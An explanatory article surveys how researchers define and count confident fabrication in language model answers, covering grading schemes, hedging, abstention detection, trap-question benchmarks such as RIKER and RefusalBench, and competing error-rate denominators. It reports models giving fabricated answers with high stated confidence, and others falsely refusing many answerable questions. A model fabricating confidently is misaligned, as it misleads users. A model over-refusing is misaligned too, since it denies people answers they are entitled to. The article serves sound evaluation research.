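# Measuring confident fabrication in language model answers: how the metrics are defined and how overlap thresholds change them

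## What is a confident fabrication, and what must be decided before it can be counted?

A confident fabrication is a specific answer that is false or unsupported and is given without any warning of doubt. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce one when a question goes beyond what they learned in training. Researchers usually call this "hallucination", a broader term that also covers mistakes in summaries and translations. To measure confident fabrication, they ask a model a set of questions, compare each response with a stored correct answer (the reference answer), label the response and report a rate.

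Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, but the name it gave does not have those initials. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know or asked where the acronym came from.

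All three answers look like fabrications, but counting them as confident fabrications requires a definition of "confident" and a correct answer to compare them with. ChatGPT's reply opened with a remark that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, while DeepSeek's began "Of course!" Whether both are equally confident depends on the definition. Kalai and colleagues do not print the right expansion, and an acronym can have several, so a benchmark that used this question would have to choose a reference answer first.

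### The possible outcomes of a question

Responses are usually graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each. In SimpleQA, a response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way. Any other response, such as "I don't know" or a suggestion to look the matter up, counts as not attempted, or an abstention. Later graders often count requests for more context as abstentions too.

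*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, adds a grade for partly correct answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. "28.0" counts as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as an abstention. "25" is accurate but not precise enough, so it counts as partly correct. A scheme without that grade has to give "25" a different one, and the error rate depends on which it uses.

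A hedge is a specific answer given with an expression of doubt, such as "I think it is 28.0, but I'm not sure." Right and wrong answers can both be hedged, so hedging can't simply be added as another outcome. Wei and colleagues ignore the doubt and grade a hedged answer as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer. The grader prompt in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) keeps the same rule. Kalai and colleagues also use the three grades, but call them "deliberately simple" and would like evaluations that can handle a phrase such as "I would guess".

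### Four meanings of "confident"

In the loosest sense, a confident answer is any answer the model gave when it could have abstained. Nearly all the published rates use this definition. By it, all three PGGB answers are confident, and so is a wrong answer given with apologies.

A stricter definition depends on how the answer is worded. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, define a hallucination as a statement "presented without qualifying language" that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. Their medical examples of qualifying language include saying that symptoms could be a sign of one illness but also of another, and advising the reader to consult a healthcare provider. The advice is a weak sign of doubt, because a chatbot can add it to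 every medical answer, and a false diagnosis would then fall outside the definition. The definition also treats error very broadly, since "unverified" includes true statements that lack an adequate source.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wording test changes a count. The researchers asked five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key piece of information removed, and coded the wording of every answer separately from its correctness. Of the wrong answers, 24.7% carried a hedge such as "I think" or "might", 73.2% were plain statements or had a mild qualifier such as "likely", and 2.1% used emphatic words such as "definitely". So the confident share of the same errors is 100% if every wrong answer counts as confident, 75.3% if the answer must carry no hedge, and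 2.1% if it must sound emphatic. Norman and colleagues' definition would probably give a share somewhat below 75.3%, because "likely" is qualifying language too.

Confidence can also mean the number a model gives when asked how confident it is. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three models which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter, and always let them answer that no such article exists or that they were unsure. Of the fabricated citations, 91.1% came with a stated confidence of 0.8 or more, so a cut-off at 0.8 would remove only 8.9% of them from the count. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or above out of 100, so the confidence condition excluded none of them and the model's "confident wrong" rate of 17.1% is the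 same as its error rate.

When a model states its confidence as a number, measuring confident fabrication can also be confused with measuring calibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have a calibration error of zero, if it stated 0% confidence each time.

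The last meaning of "confident" concerns the model's internal state, however it words the answer. The simplest measure is the probability the model assigns to its answer while generating it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) gave small open models questions that each model could answer correctly when asked directly, then reworded the prompts until errors appeared. Between 9% and 43% of those errors came with high internal certainty, so a search for low probabilities would miss them. Providers also may not supply the probabilities. The cloud service that Sadi and colleagues used returned empty probability fields on every call. A workaround is to ask the same question many times. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as a sign of confidence.

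Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define a hallucination as a confident error. They call a wrong answer with an appropriate hedge "a hypothesis offered for consideration". A hedge is appropriate when the doubt it expresses matches the model's own uncertainty, roughly its tendency to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Hedging every answer would not meet this standard, because the user would learn nothing from the hedges about any one answer. This standard reflects what a user needs better than a list of hedging phrases does, but it is much harder to score because a grader would need both the text and an estimate of the model's internal state for every response.

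That cost goes some way to explain why most metrics stop at the first meaning. Even *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), which uses the term "confident fabrication" in its title, rests its main result on the abstention rate. It tests models on clinical speech transcripts that contain no information about the speaker's pain, where the most a model could justifiably report is how pain scores are spread across the population. A secondary score weights each prediction by its confidence:

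$$\text{confidence}\times\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{H(\text{model})}{H(P_0)}\right)$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and H(P₀) is the entropy of the population's scores, 2.61 bits. A model scores 0 if it reproduces the population spread and 1 if it assigns all probability to a single pain score with full confidence. A model with half the population's entropy and a confidence of 0.9 would score 0.45. Most benchmarks have no such reference point for how much certainty the evidence allows.

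### Faithfulness and factual correctness

"Wrong" is just as hard to define. A response can be wrong because the reference answer does not support it or because it is untrue. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) write these two criteria as formulas in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let *a* be the response, *R* the set of reference answers, and claims(*a*) the separate factual claims in the response. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim *c*, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim. The bold 1 equals 1, for a hallucination, when the condition in brackets holds, and 0 otherwise.

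$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists c\in\text{claims}(a): R\not\models c\right]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists c\in\text{claims}(a): R\models\neg c\ \lor\ \left(\text{verifiable}(c)\land\neg\text{true}(c)\right)\right]$$

Under faithfulness, an answer gets a label of 1 if it makes even one claim that the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it gets a 1 only if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable detail (a date, a name, a number) that is false. The evidence that the detail is false may come from outside the reference.

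The examples below use the question "What is the capital of France?" with the reference answer "Paris". They adapt those in Valjakka and colleagues' instructions to their annotators.

| Response | What it contains | Faithfulness label | Factual-correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | Right core answer alone | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | Right core, false extra detail | 1 | 1 |
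| "Lyon." | Wrong core answer | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine." | Right core, true extra detail | 1 | 0 |

The criteria differ only in the last row. The one-word reference doesn't mention the Seine, so the detail is unsupported, but it is true and nothing contradicts it. Faithfulness is the sensible criterion for a summary of a contract, because a true fact from elsewhere does not belong there. For a trivia question, it penalizes a model for being informative. Such cases are not rare, because chatbots often elaborate and reference answers are often only a word or two long. Valjakka and colleagues found that the choice of criterion changes automatic labels a good deal.

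An answer can get a label of 0 without being right. Under factual correctness, "I am not sure" gets a 0 because it makes no false claim, and so does a vague reply that makes no specific claim. A single false detail changes the label of the whole response to 1, so long responses are more likely to get a 1 than short ones. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being true, a response with ten claims would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim.

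Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use a different standard. For a question without an accompanying text, they call an answer a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. A falsehood that the model learned from its training data is then a failure of factuality but not a hallucination. By this standard, DeepSeek's expansion of PGGB as "Perfect Guard Group Buy" would not be a hallucination if a web page in its training data had given the same expansion. Outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so Bang and colleagues draw their questions from Wikipedia and assume that the models have seen it. In practice, their graders still compare answers with a reference. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that benchmark designers should state such assumptions about what counts as truth. That seems a minimum requirement when "hallucination" is used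 for all of these standards.

### Three decisions behind every rate

Anyone who reports a fabrication rate has to decide what counts as an answer, what counts as wrong, and what to divide the number of wrong answers by. Some rates divide by all questions. Bang and colleagues divide by the questions that the model did not refuse. Jackson and colleagues divide by the questions that the model did not get fully right, so their denominator includes abstentions but excludes fully correct answers.

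An invented example shows how much these decisions can change the result. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 40 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 30. Eight of the wrong answers are hedged, and ten of the correct ones add a true detail that the reference answer lacks.

| Rule for labelling | Wrong answers | Share of all questions | Share of attempted questions | Share of questions not answered correctly |
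|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness, hedged errors count as wrong | 30 | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| Factual correctness, hedged errors count as abstentions | 22 | 22% | 35% | 37% |
| Faithfulness, hedged errors count as wrong | 40 | 40% | 57% | 57% |

Every cell uses the same responses and every rate is calculated correctly, yet the rates range from 22% to 57%. A reader who compares one laboratory's 22% with another's 57% would conclude that the first laboratory's model fabricates far less, even though both laboratories could have tested the same model.

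### Errors in the labels

Labels can still be wrong after the criterion is fixed. A false positive is an acceptable response labelled "fabricated", and a false negative is a fabricated response labelled acceptable. Both depend on what the label is meant to measure. If the aim is to measure factual correctness but the labeller judges faithfulness, the answer about the Seine becomes a false positive.

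To check labels, researchers compare two labellers, often a person and a program, and report Cohen's kappa (κ), which is their agreement corrected for chance. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Valjakka and colleagues' two human annotators gave the same label to 271 of 300 responses, or 90.3%. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so κ is 0.808, which is still a strong result.

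A high κ does not guarantee that the labels are right. Sadi and colleagues' two raters reached a κ of 0.853 on correctness, but an audit then found that both had been marking requests for clarification as incorrect, although the rubric called for "abstained". They had agreed on all 19 such replies in the part of the data that both scored. The team changed 247 labels, about one in six of the factual responses.

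## How is a fabricated answer told apart from a refusal or a hedge?

Sadi and colleagues' raters misjudged replies that contained no answer. Such replies are harder to classify than they look, because a chatbot that lacks an answer may also explain what is missing, offer a related fact and suggest where to look. A grader must then decide whether any of that counts as an answer. Researchers use a fixed code, a keyword rule or a model judge to decide, and the choice of method can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

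### Codes, keywords and judges

Abstentions are easiest to detect when the researcher has chosen their wording, because the grader then has little to interpret. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave models a question with one or more passages and told them either to answer from the passages or to return a refusal code, such as REFUSE_INFO_MISSING_IN_CONTEXT. But this instruction is also a hint that some questions have no answer. Users don't normally give that hint, so a model may refuse more often under such a prompt than in ordinary use.

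When responses are in free text, a script can search them for typical phrases. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, wrote such a rule to evaluate a system that answers questions about Korean regional policy. MARO is a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, which means that it searches a collection of documents, here 245 policy reports, and has a language model write an answer from the passages it finds. The researchers compared it with a simpler "vanilla" RAG system on 100 questions, 10 of which the reports cannot answer. Their script sorts responses as follows:

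- A clean refusal contains the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and is shorter than 400 characters.
- A hedge contains that phrase but runs to 400 characters or more, or it contains one of seven other phrases, such as "not stated".
- Anything else is an answer.

The rule is easy to run and consistent, but it makes predictable errors. The script would code "The report says that the cause of the fire cannot be confirmed" as a refusal, even though it could be a correct answer. It would count a refusal as an answer if the wording was not on the list. It would code a short reply saying only that the figure is "not stated" as a hedge, because the seven extra phrases count as hedging in a reply of any length.

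The last of these errors could affect the comparison. The vanilla system's prompt included an instruction to reply "this cannot be confirmed in the retrieved material" whenever the passages lacked the answer, so its refusals contain the exact phrase that the script searches for. If MARO words a refusal differently, the script could count it as a hedge.

The table gives the script's counts for the first of three runs. The "guard" is an optional step that replaces MARO's answer with a fixed refusal if a check finds support for fewer than half of the answer's claims.

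| System | 10 unanswerable questions: refused / hedged / answered | 90 answerable questions: refused / hedged / answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RAG | 10 / 0 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 72 |
| MARO | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 89 |
| MARO with guard | 7 / 3 / 0 | 11 / 1 / 78 |

MARO hedged on eight of the ten unanswerable questions in one of the other two runs and seven in the other. One question asked for Cheongju's 2024 budget for its demand-responsive bus service. MARO replied that the material did not state the figure, then described the city's subsidies for ordinary city and rural buses in 2019 and 2020. Unlike a hedge such as "I think it is 28.0, but I'm not sure", this reply gave no figure for the budget in question. It answered a different question, perhaps accurately. Khoeurn and colleagues argue that such a reply can mislead a policy reader as much as a confident wrong answer. That seems too strong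 when the reply openly names the other years, though a hurried reader could still copy the wrong number.

A study with only two categories, answers and abstentions, must count each hedge as one or the other. In the first run, MARO answered one of the ten unanswerable questions if hedges count as abstentions, and all ten if they count as answers. The fabrication rate for the same ten responses is therefore either 10% or 100%, and neither figure shows that nine of them were hedges.

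A model judge could in principle recognize a refusal by its meaning rather than its wording. Khoeurn and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4 31B to score every response and record whether the system had abstained correctly. Human reviewers rated the two systems' first-run responses to the unanswerable questions, which gave 80 verdicts on whether a response had declined to answer. The model judge's abstention field matched 45 of these verdicts, compared with 67 for the keyword rule and about 40 expected from a coin toss.

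The rule's result is less impressive than it looks. The reviewers rated responses in pairs, so 40 of the 80 verdicts concern each system, and the script had coded all of the vanilla system's responses as refusals and none of MARO's. Half of the script's verdicts were thus "refused", which puts chance agreement at 50% whatever the reviewers said:

$$\kappa=\frac{67/80-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.675$$

A rule based only on which system wrote the response would have scored exactly the same. The 67 matches show that people mostly saw the vanilla system as refusing and MARO as not refusing, but they don't establish that the script can distinguish a refusal from a hedge within one system's output. Nobody checked its boundary between hedges and answers by hand.

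The judge may have performed poorly partly because of the question the researchers gave it. "Did the system abstain correctly?" combines two questions, whether the response declined and whether declining was right. One human reviewer had a similar problem. The reviewer thought the item was about whether a refusal would be appropriate, and had to rate all ten unanswerable questions again under a clearer instruction.

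Material outside the response also affected the judge's scores. The researchers had the judge score the same 100 MARO responses twice, once with a record of the system's verification step and once without. It gave 95 the same correctness score both times and the other five a higher score with the record. One of those five, a response to an unanswerable question, went from 0 (failure) to 2 (success).

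SimpleQA's three-way grader has an easier task because it can compare each response with a reference answer. An unanswerable question has no reference answer, so the judge must work out from the text alone what the response asserts. One study of ten questions shows that a good record at grading right and wrong answers doesn't guarantee that a model judge can do this, but it can't establish that model judges are bad at it in general.

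### One reply, opposite labels

Many studies use only two labels, so even a perfectly detected abstention has to be given one of them. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) use responses labelled "truthful" or "hallucinated" to train detectors meant to spot hallucinations in models not used in training. They count a response as truthful if it agrees in meaning with the reference answer or explicitly abstains, for instance by stating that the model does not know, and as hallucinated if it commits to an answer that disagrees with the reference.

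*MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead groups abstentions with wrong answers. It tests whether medical assistants remember what 20 simulated patients have told them over a year of consultations, including safety-critical facts such as allergies. Each response to its 1,939 questions scores 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. If a question asks which drug a patient is allergic to, an assistant that replies "I have no record of that" gets the same 0 as one that names the wrong drug, although the second reply is much more dangerous.

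This is fair as a measure of memory, since the assistant has failed to remember whether it answers wrongly or abstains. But subtracting accuracy from 100% and calling the remainder hallucination wrongly includes the abstentions. The hypothetical model from earlier gave 40 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 abstentions. Deng and colleagues' labels would make 30% of its responses hallucinated, while counting everything that isn't correct would make it 60%.

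For confident fabrication, Deng and colleagues' choice is the better of the two, and it agrees with the factual-correctness criterion. But under it, a model that abstained on every question would count as 100% truthful, and a detector could get part of its score by recognizing the words "I don't know", which a simple keyword search can do. It is also unclear how to label a reply like the one about Cheongju's buses, which states that the answer is missing and then carries on. Giving abstentions a third label, or leaving them out of a detector's test, would avoid most of these problems.

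### Questions with no right answer

A question that has no answer makes the comparison with a reference answer unnecessary. Any specific reply must be wrong, so there is no overlap to compute and no threshold to choose. The difficulty is to be certain that no answer exists. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, gets this certainty by writing the answers before the documents. His benchmark, RIKER, works in four steps:

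1. A program fills a database with invented people, properties and companies, and with the relations between them.
2. Templates turn the records into documents: commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The names and relations stay consistent, so the agent who closes a lease can turn up again in a field report and a staff evaluation. No language model takes part in the writing.
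3. The program generates questions from the database and looks up the correct answers there.
4. For one type of trap question, it takes a name from the part of the name pool that no document has used.

The model under test receives the whole collection in its prompt. The trap names appear nowhere in the documents, but they look just like the names that do, so a model can't reject them for sounding odd. The only correct reply to a question about a trap name is "Unknown" or something equivalent. Other trap questions ask for a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause, and the correct reply to those is "N/A".

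RIKER needs neither an overlap score nor a model judge, but it still has to recognize an abstention. It does this mostly through the questions, which specify the form of the final answer. It also has no middle category, since the rates of correct abstention and fabrication on the trap questions add up to 100% in Roig's results. A garbled reply would therefore count as a fabrication, and MARO's kind of hedge would have to be counted as either an abstention or a fabrication.

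Roig reports three related measures. *Grounding* (G) is the share of correct answers to questions about facts that a single document contains. *Fabrication* (F) is the share of trap questions on which the model failed to abstain. *Faithfulness* combines the two sets of questions. With n_G ordinary questions and n_F trap questions,

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{n_G\,G+n_F\,(1-F)}{n_G+n_F}$$

All three exclude questions that require counting or adding across documents, because a wrong total can come from bad arithmetic or a missed document.

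Faithfulness is broader than the everyday business meaning of hallucination, a confidently wrong answer when the right one was available, although Roig says the two match. A model that replies "Unknown" when the lease plainly states the rent loses as much faithfulness as one that invents a rent. Deng and colleagues would call that "Unknown" truthful.

The next table shows four of the 24 models that Roig tested on a collection of 369 documents totaling 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

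| Model | Grounding | Fabrication | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 94.8% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.3% | 30.4% | 85.3% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 32.1% | 96.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8% | 32.9% | 17.4% |

DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, found 88.3% of the facts that were there but invented an answer to 30.4% of the trap questions. Its faithfulness score was still about 85% (5/6 × 88.3% + 1/6 × 69.6%), because the test had about five ordinary questions for every trap question. With equal numbers of both, the same behaviour would give 79%. The separate rates are more useful because they don't depend on how many trap questions the designer chose to include.

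The fabrication rate isn't enough to judge a model by either. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, fabricated about as often as DeepSeek-V3 but found hardly any of the facts. A program that replied "Unknown" to everything would have a fabrication rate of zero but would be useless.

These rates come from few questions. The 128,000-token test had about 30 trap questions and the 32,000-token test about 11, each asked eight times. Repeating a question shows how much a model varies from run to run, but it doesn't add new questions. Qwen3-Next-80B fabricated on 40.9% of the trap questions in the 32,000-token test and only 9.6% in the 128,000-token test, an odd improvement that Roig attributes to the small number of questions.

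In a further experiment, he used sets of 150 ordinary and 150 trap questions. GLM-4.5 ranked first in grounding, at 96.7%, and fabricated answers to 2.1% of the trap questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked second in grounding, at 95.1%, but fabricated answers to 17.3% of the trap questions, about eight times as often as GLM-4.5.

### The larger follow-up

Three months later, Roig (2026) repeated the exercise in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* with more questions, 35 open-weight models and 172 billion tokens of input and output. He ran every model at four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) and used three makes of chip. The make of chip hardly affected the results. For each length of document collection, he reported each model's lowest fabrication rate across these conditions.

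| Length of the collection | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% | GLM 4.5 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% | GLM 4.5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% | Qwen3 Next 80B |

At 32,000 tokens, the median model fabricated on about a quarter of the trap questions. Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated on 7.04%, which supports the view that its odd earlier figure of 40.9% was a fluke of a small test.

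The last row of the table has a different model in it because GLM 4.5 could not take 200,000 tokens of input, so the apparent rise in fabrication of more than eightfold compares different models. The fabrication rate of Qwen3 Next 80B, which Roig tested at all three lengths, rose from 7.04% to 7.99% to 10.25%. Other models had much steeper increases. GLM 4.6 also started at 7.04%, but reached 13.75% at the middle length and 69.53% at the longest. A few weak models even fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Longer input usually makes fabrication worse, but the increase varies too much between models to summarize with a single multiplier.

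These are all best-case figures, because Roig picked each model's most favourable temperature after seeing the results. Someone installing the model wouldn't know that temperature in advance. The common advice to set the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the best case, since a higher setting gave less fabrication in 53% of the combinations of model, length and chip, though often only slightly.

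The follow-up also gives better evidence that finding facts and declining to invent them are separate abilities. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same grounding at 32,000 tokens, 91.47% and 90.18%, but fabrication rates of 3.37% and 49.50%. A test with questions only about facts in the documents would score the two models about the same. Roig expresses such differences as a "gap", grounding plus fabrication minus 100, which assumes that a model with 90% grounding should fabricate about 10% of the time. There is no particular reason to expect that, because the two rates come from different questions.

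Roig describes the fabrication rate as a rate for questions about non-existent entities, but the figure also includes questions about missing details. The label "fabrication" fits errors on the second type a little less well. For example, a model that gives a pet deposit for a lease without one may have copied it from the neighboring lease, which is closer to misreading than to invention. Separate rates for the two types of trap question would show how much of the total comes from each.

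### Refusing too little and refusing too much

RIKER's fabrication rate is a *missed refusal rate*, the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers anyway. The opposite error is measured by the *false refusal rate*, the share of answerable questions that the model refuses. RIKER counts false refusals as grounding errors, without separating them from misread rents and dates.

The vanilla system in the Korean study shows why both rates matter. It missed no refusals, but it falsely refused 18 of the 90 answerable questions (20%). In 8 of those 18 cases, the system had found at least one passage with relevant evidence, and Khoeurn and colleagues suspect that the strict instruction in its prompt caused the refusal. But it had found all the relevant passages in only one case, so some of the other refusals may have been reasonable given the passages it had.

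Muhamed and colleagues built their benchmark to measure both rates. For the single-passage version, they started from 100 questions that all the leading models in the study could answer. Four language models then altered the question or the passage to introduce one of six defects, each at three strengths. A competent model should still be able to answer at the lowest strength but should refuse at the other two. The four models checked one another's alterations, and the final set of 1,600 items includes only those that all four approved.

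On this version, models that falsely refused fewer answerable questions generally missed more of the refusals they should have made, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, falsely refused 62.8% of the answerable questions and missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made. OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, falsely refused 17.8% and missed 21.5%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have no answer. At these rates, GPT-4o would answer about 4 of those 100 and refuse about 565 of the other 900, while o4-mini would answer about 22 and refuse about 160. GPT-4o would give about 17 fewer unwarranted answers than o4-mini but refuse about 405 more answerable questions. A report that gave only the missed refusal rate would make GPT-4o look five times as good as o4-mini.

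The calculation makes GPT-4o look worse than it would in real use. The "answerable" questions in RefusalBench all contain a mild defect, which can lead a cautious model to refuse. GPT-4o's false refusal rate on ordinary questions would probably be much lower. Its low missed refusal rate, 4.3%, is also uncertain. An expert who checked 180 of the single-passage items rejected 6.9% of them as faulty in some way, a larger share than GPT-4o's misses, so some of those misses could be due to faulty questions.

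A missed refusal is also not always a fabrication. The six defects are ambiguity, contradictory passages, missing information, false premises, a mismatch in the level of detail, and requests for an opinion that the facts can't settle. If a passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, a model that replies "$10 million" has hidden the conflict, but it hasn't invented the number. A model that says which of two paintings is more beautiful, when the passage gives only their dimensions, has expressed a preference. Under Muhamed and colleagues' rules, both models should have refused, but neither reply is as clearly a fabrication as stating a rent for a tenant who does not exist.

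A model can also be right to refuse but give the wrong reason. Muhamed and colleagues count a refusal as accurate only if the model returns the code for the right defect. On the single-passage version of their benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy, 73.0%. Claude models missed about 11% of the required refusals there, which leaves roughly 16% of the unanswerable questions where the model rightly declined but gave the wrong reason. A wrong reason matters to a user who wants to know what to fix, but it isn't a fabricated answer. Counting everything outside "refusal accuracy" as fabrication therefore overstates how often models fabricate.

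In a variant of their test, Muhamed and colleagues had models add one of five confidence levels to every answer or refusal. Depending on the model, between 73% and 99% of all responses had the highest level, 90% to 100% certainty, so a cut-off on stated confidence can't separate many unanswerable questions from the rest. Claude Sonnet 4's responses at that level were right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1's 40.6%.

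### How close are invented entities to real questions?

Roig claims that success on his synthetic documents does not guarantee success on real ones, but that a system that can't extract known facts from synthetic documents will fail on real documents too. The first claim is certainly right, since his leases contain no scanning errors, inconsistent formats or contradictions between sources. The second is less certain because hundreds of documents from the same few templates probably resemble one another more than the files in most offices do, and some of the errors may be mix-ups that the templates encourage.

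The trap questions raise a similar doubt. A user who asks about a tenant missing from the files may well have misspelt a name. The helpful reply would be "I can't find that name. Did you mean this one?", perhaps with the other tenant's rent. RIKER excludes such near misses by design, and its scoring doesn't handle that reply well. Real unanswerable questions can also concern things that exist. For example, Cheongju has a demand-responsive bus service, and the reports contain bus subsidies for other years. A model is more likely to fabricate an answer to a question like that than to one about a name that appears nowhere in the files.

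Muhamed and colleagues' results suggest that questions about invented entities may be among the easier ones for models to refuse correctly. When the passage lacked the necessary information, which is the defect closest to RIKER's traps, models refused for the right reason 76% to 98% of the time. When the passage had information at the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income, the best model did so only 31.1% of the time. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because models used the "missing information" code as a catch-all for about a quarter of their responses, which raises the score only on that defect. Even so, a low fabrication rate on invented names is weak evidence that a model will rarely fabricate when the documents contain something close to an answer.

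Realistic questions have the opposite weakness, because their labels as answerable or unanswerable are uncertain. An expert reviewed all the questions in the Korean study, and the researchers documented their searches for the ten they considered unanswerable. They still say these notes don't prove that every interpretation of a question lacks an answer. Roig can be certain of his labels only because he generated every document himself. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues also ask about invented entities, but they don't supply documents. A designer who does this has to rule out a real thing with the same name anywhere in the world.

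Invented entities therefore make sense for the main count, with a smaller set of real unanswerable questions as a check. Neither would measure how often users meet fabrications, because that depends on how often they ask about something that isn't there. If 2% of the questions put to DeepSeek-V3 concerned a missing tenant or clause, a fabrication rate of 30.4% on those would mean about six such fabrications per 1,000 questions, compared with about 61 if 20% did.

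## Which fraction is the hallucination rate, and what should a wrong answer cost?

RIKER's fabrication rate has a natural denominator, the number of trap questions, which have no answers. Most benchmarks use questions that have answers. A model can answer some of them correctly but not others, and researchers can't tell in advance which ones, so several denominators are reasonable. Each choice also implies a view of how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, although researchers seldom state it.

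### Five scores from four counts

Suppose a model gives *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *p* partly correct answers and abstains on *a* questions, which makes N = c + i + p + a questions in all. Researchers commonly report one of these error rates:

$$\text{overall error rate}=\frac{i}{N}\qquad \text{per-answer error rate}=\frac{i}{c+i}\qquad \text{Omniscience rate}=\frac{i}{i+p+a}$$

The overall error rate is the chance that a question from the set gets a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) equates this with the rate of hallucination. The per-answer error rate is the chance that the model is wrong when it answers. Many papers report its complement, c/(c+i), as "selective accuracy" or "correct given attempted". Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience rate the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience. This rate is meant to show how often a model answers when it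 doesn't know, so its denominator leaves out fully correct answers.

Two further scores combine right and wrong answers in one number:

$$\text{net score}=\frac{c-i}{N}\qquad\qquad F=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+a}$$

The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and gives nothing for the rest. Jackson and colleagues multiply it by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The F-score, from Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA, is the harmonic mean of accuracy (c/N) and selective accuracy. A harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the lower of two values. Here it equals 2c/(N + c + i), and since SimpleQA has no grade for partly correct answers, N is c + i + a, which gives the formula above.

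OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its 2025 models, both long since superseded. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong, and abstained on 52. The older o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong, and abstained on 1.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, c/N | 22% | 24% |
| Overall error rate, i/N | 26% | 75% |
| Per-answer error rate, i/(c+i) | 54% | 76% |
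| Omniscience rate, i/(i+p+a) | 33% | 99% |
| Net score × 100 | −4 | −51 |
| F-score | 30% | 24% |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy and behind on every other measure, though the size of the gap varies. Its overall error rate and Omniscience rate are about three times those of gpt-5-thinking-mini. Its per-answer error rate is only 1.4 times as high, because both models were wrong more often than right when they answered. The F-scores are close because an abstention adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer does, so gpt-5-thinking-mini loses a good part of its advantage by abstaining so often.

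If two models have the same accuracy, all five scores rank the one with fewer wrong answers higher. The rankings can differ when one model answers more questions correctly and the other abstains more, which is common when comparing a large model with a small one.

### What each rate leaves out

The overall error rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), most questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included in the set. An error rate of 26% on questions chosen this way doesn't show how often the model errs in ordinary use. OpenAI also estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty, so even a perfect model might appear to get a few percent wrong. A program that always abstained would have an error rate of 0%, as it would on RIKER's trap questions.

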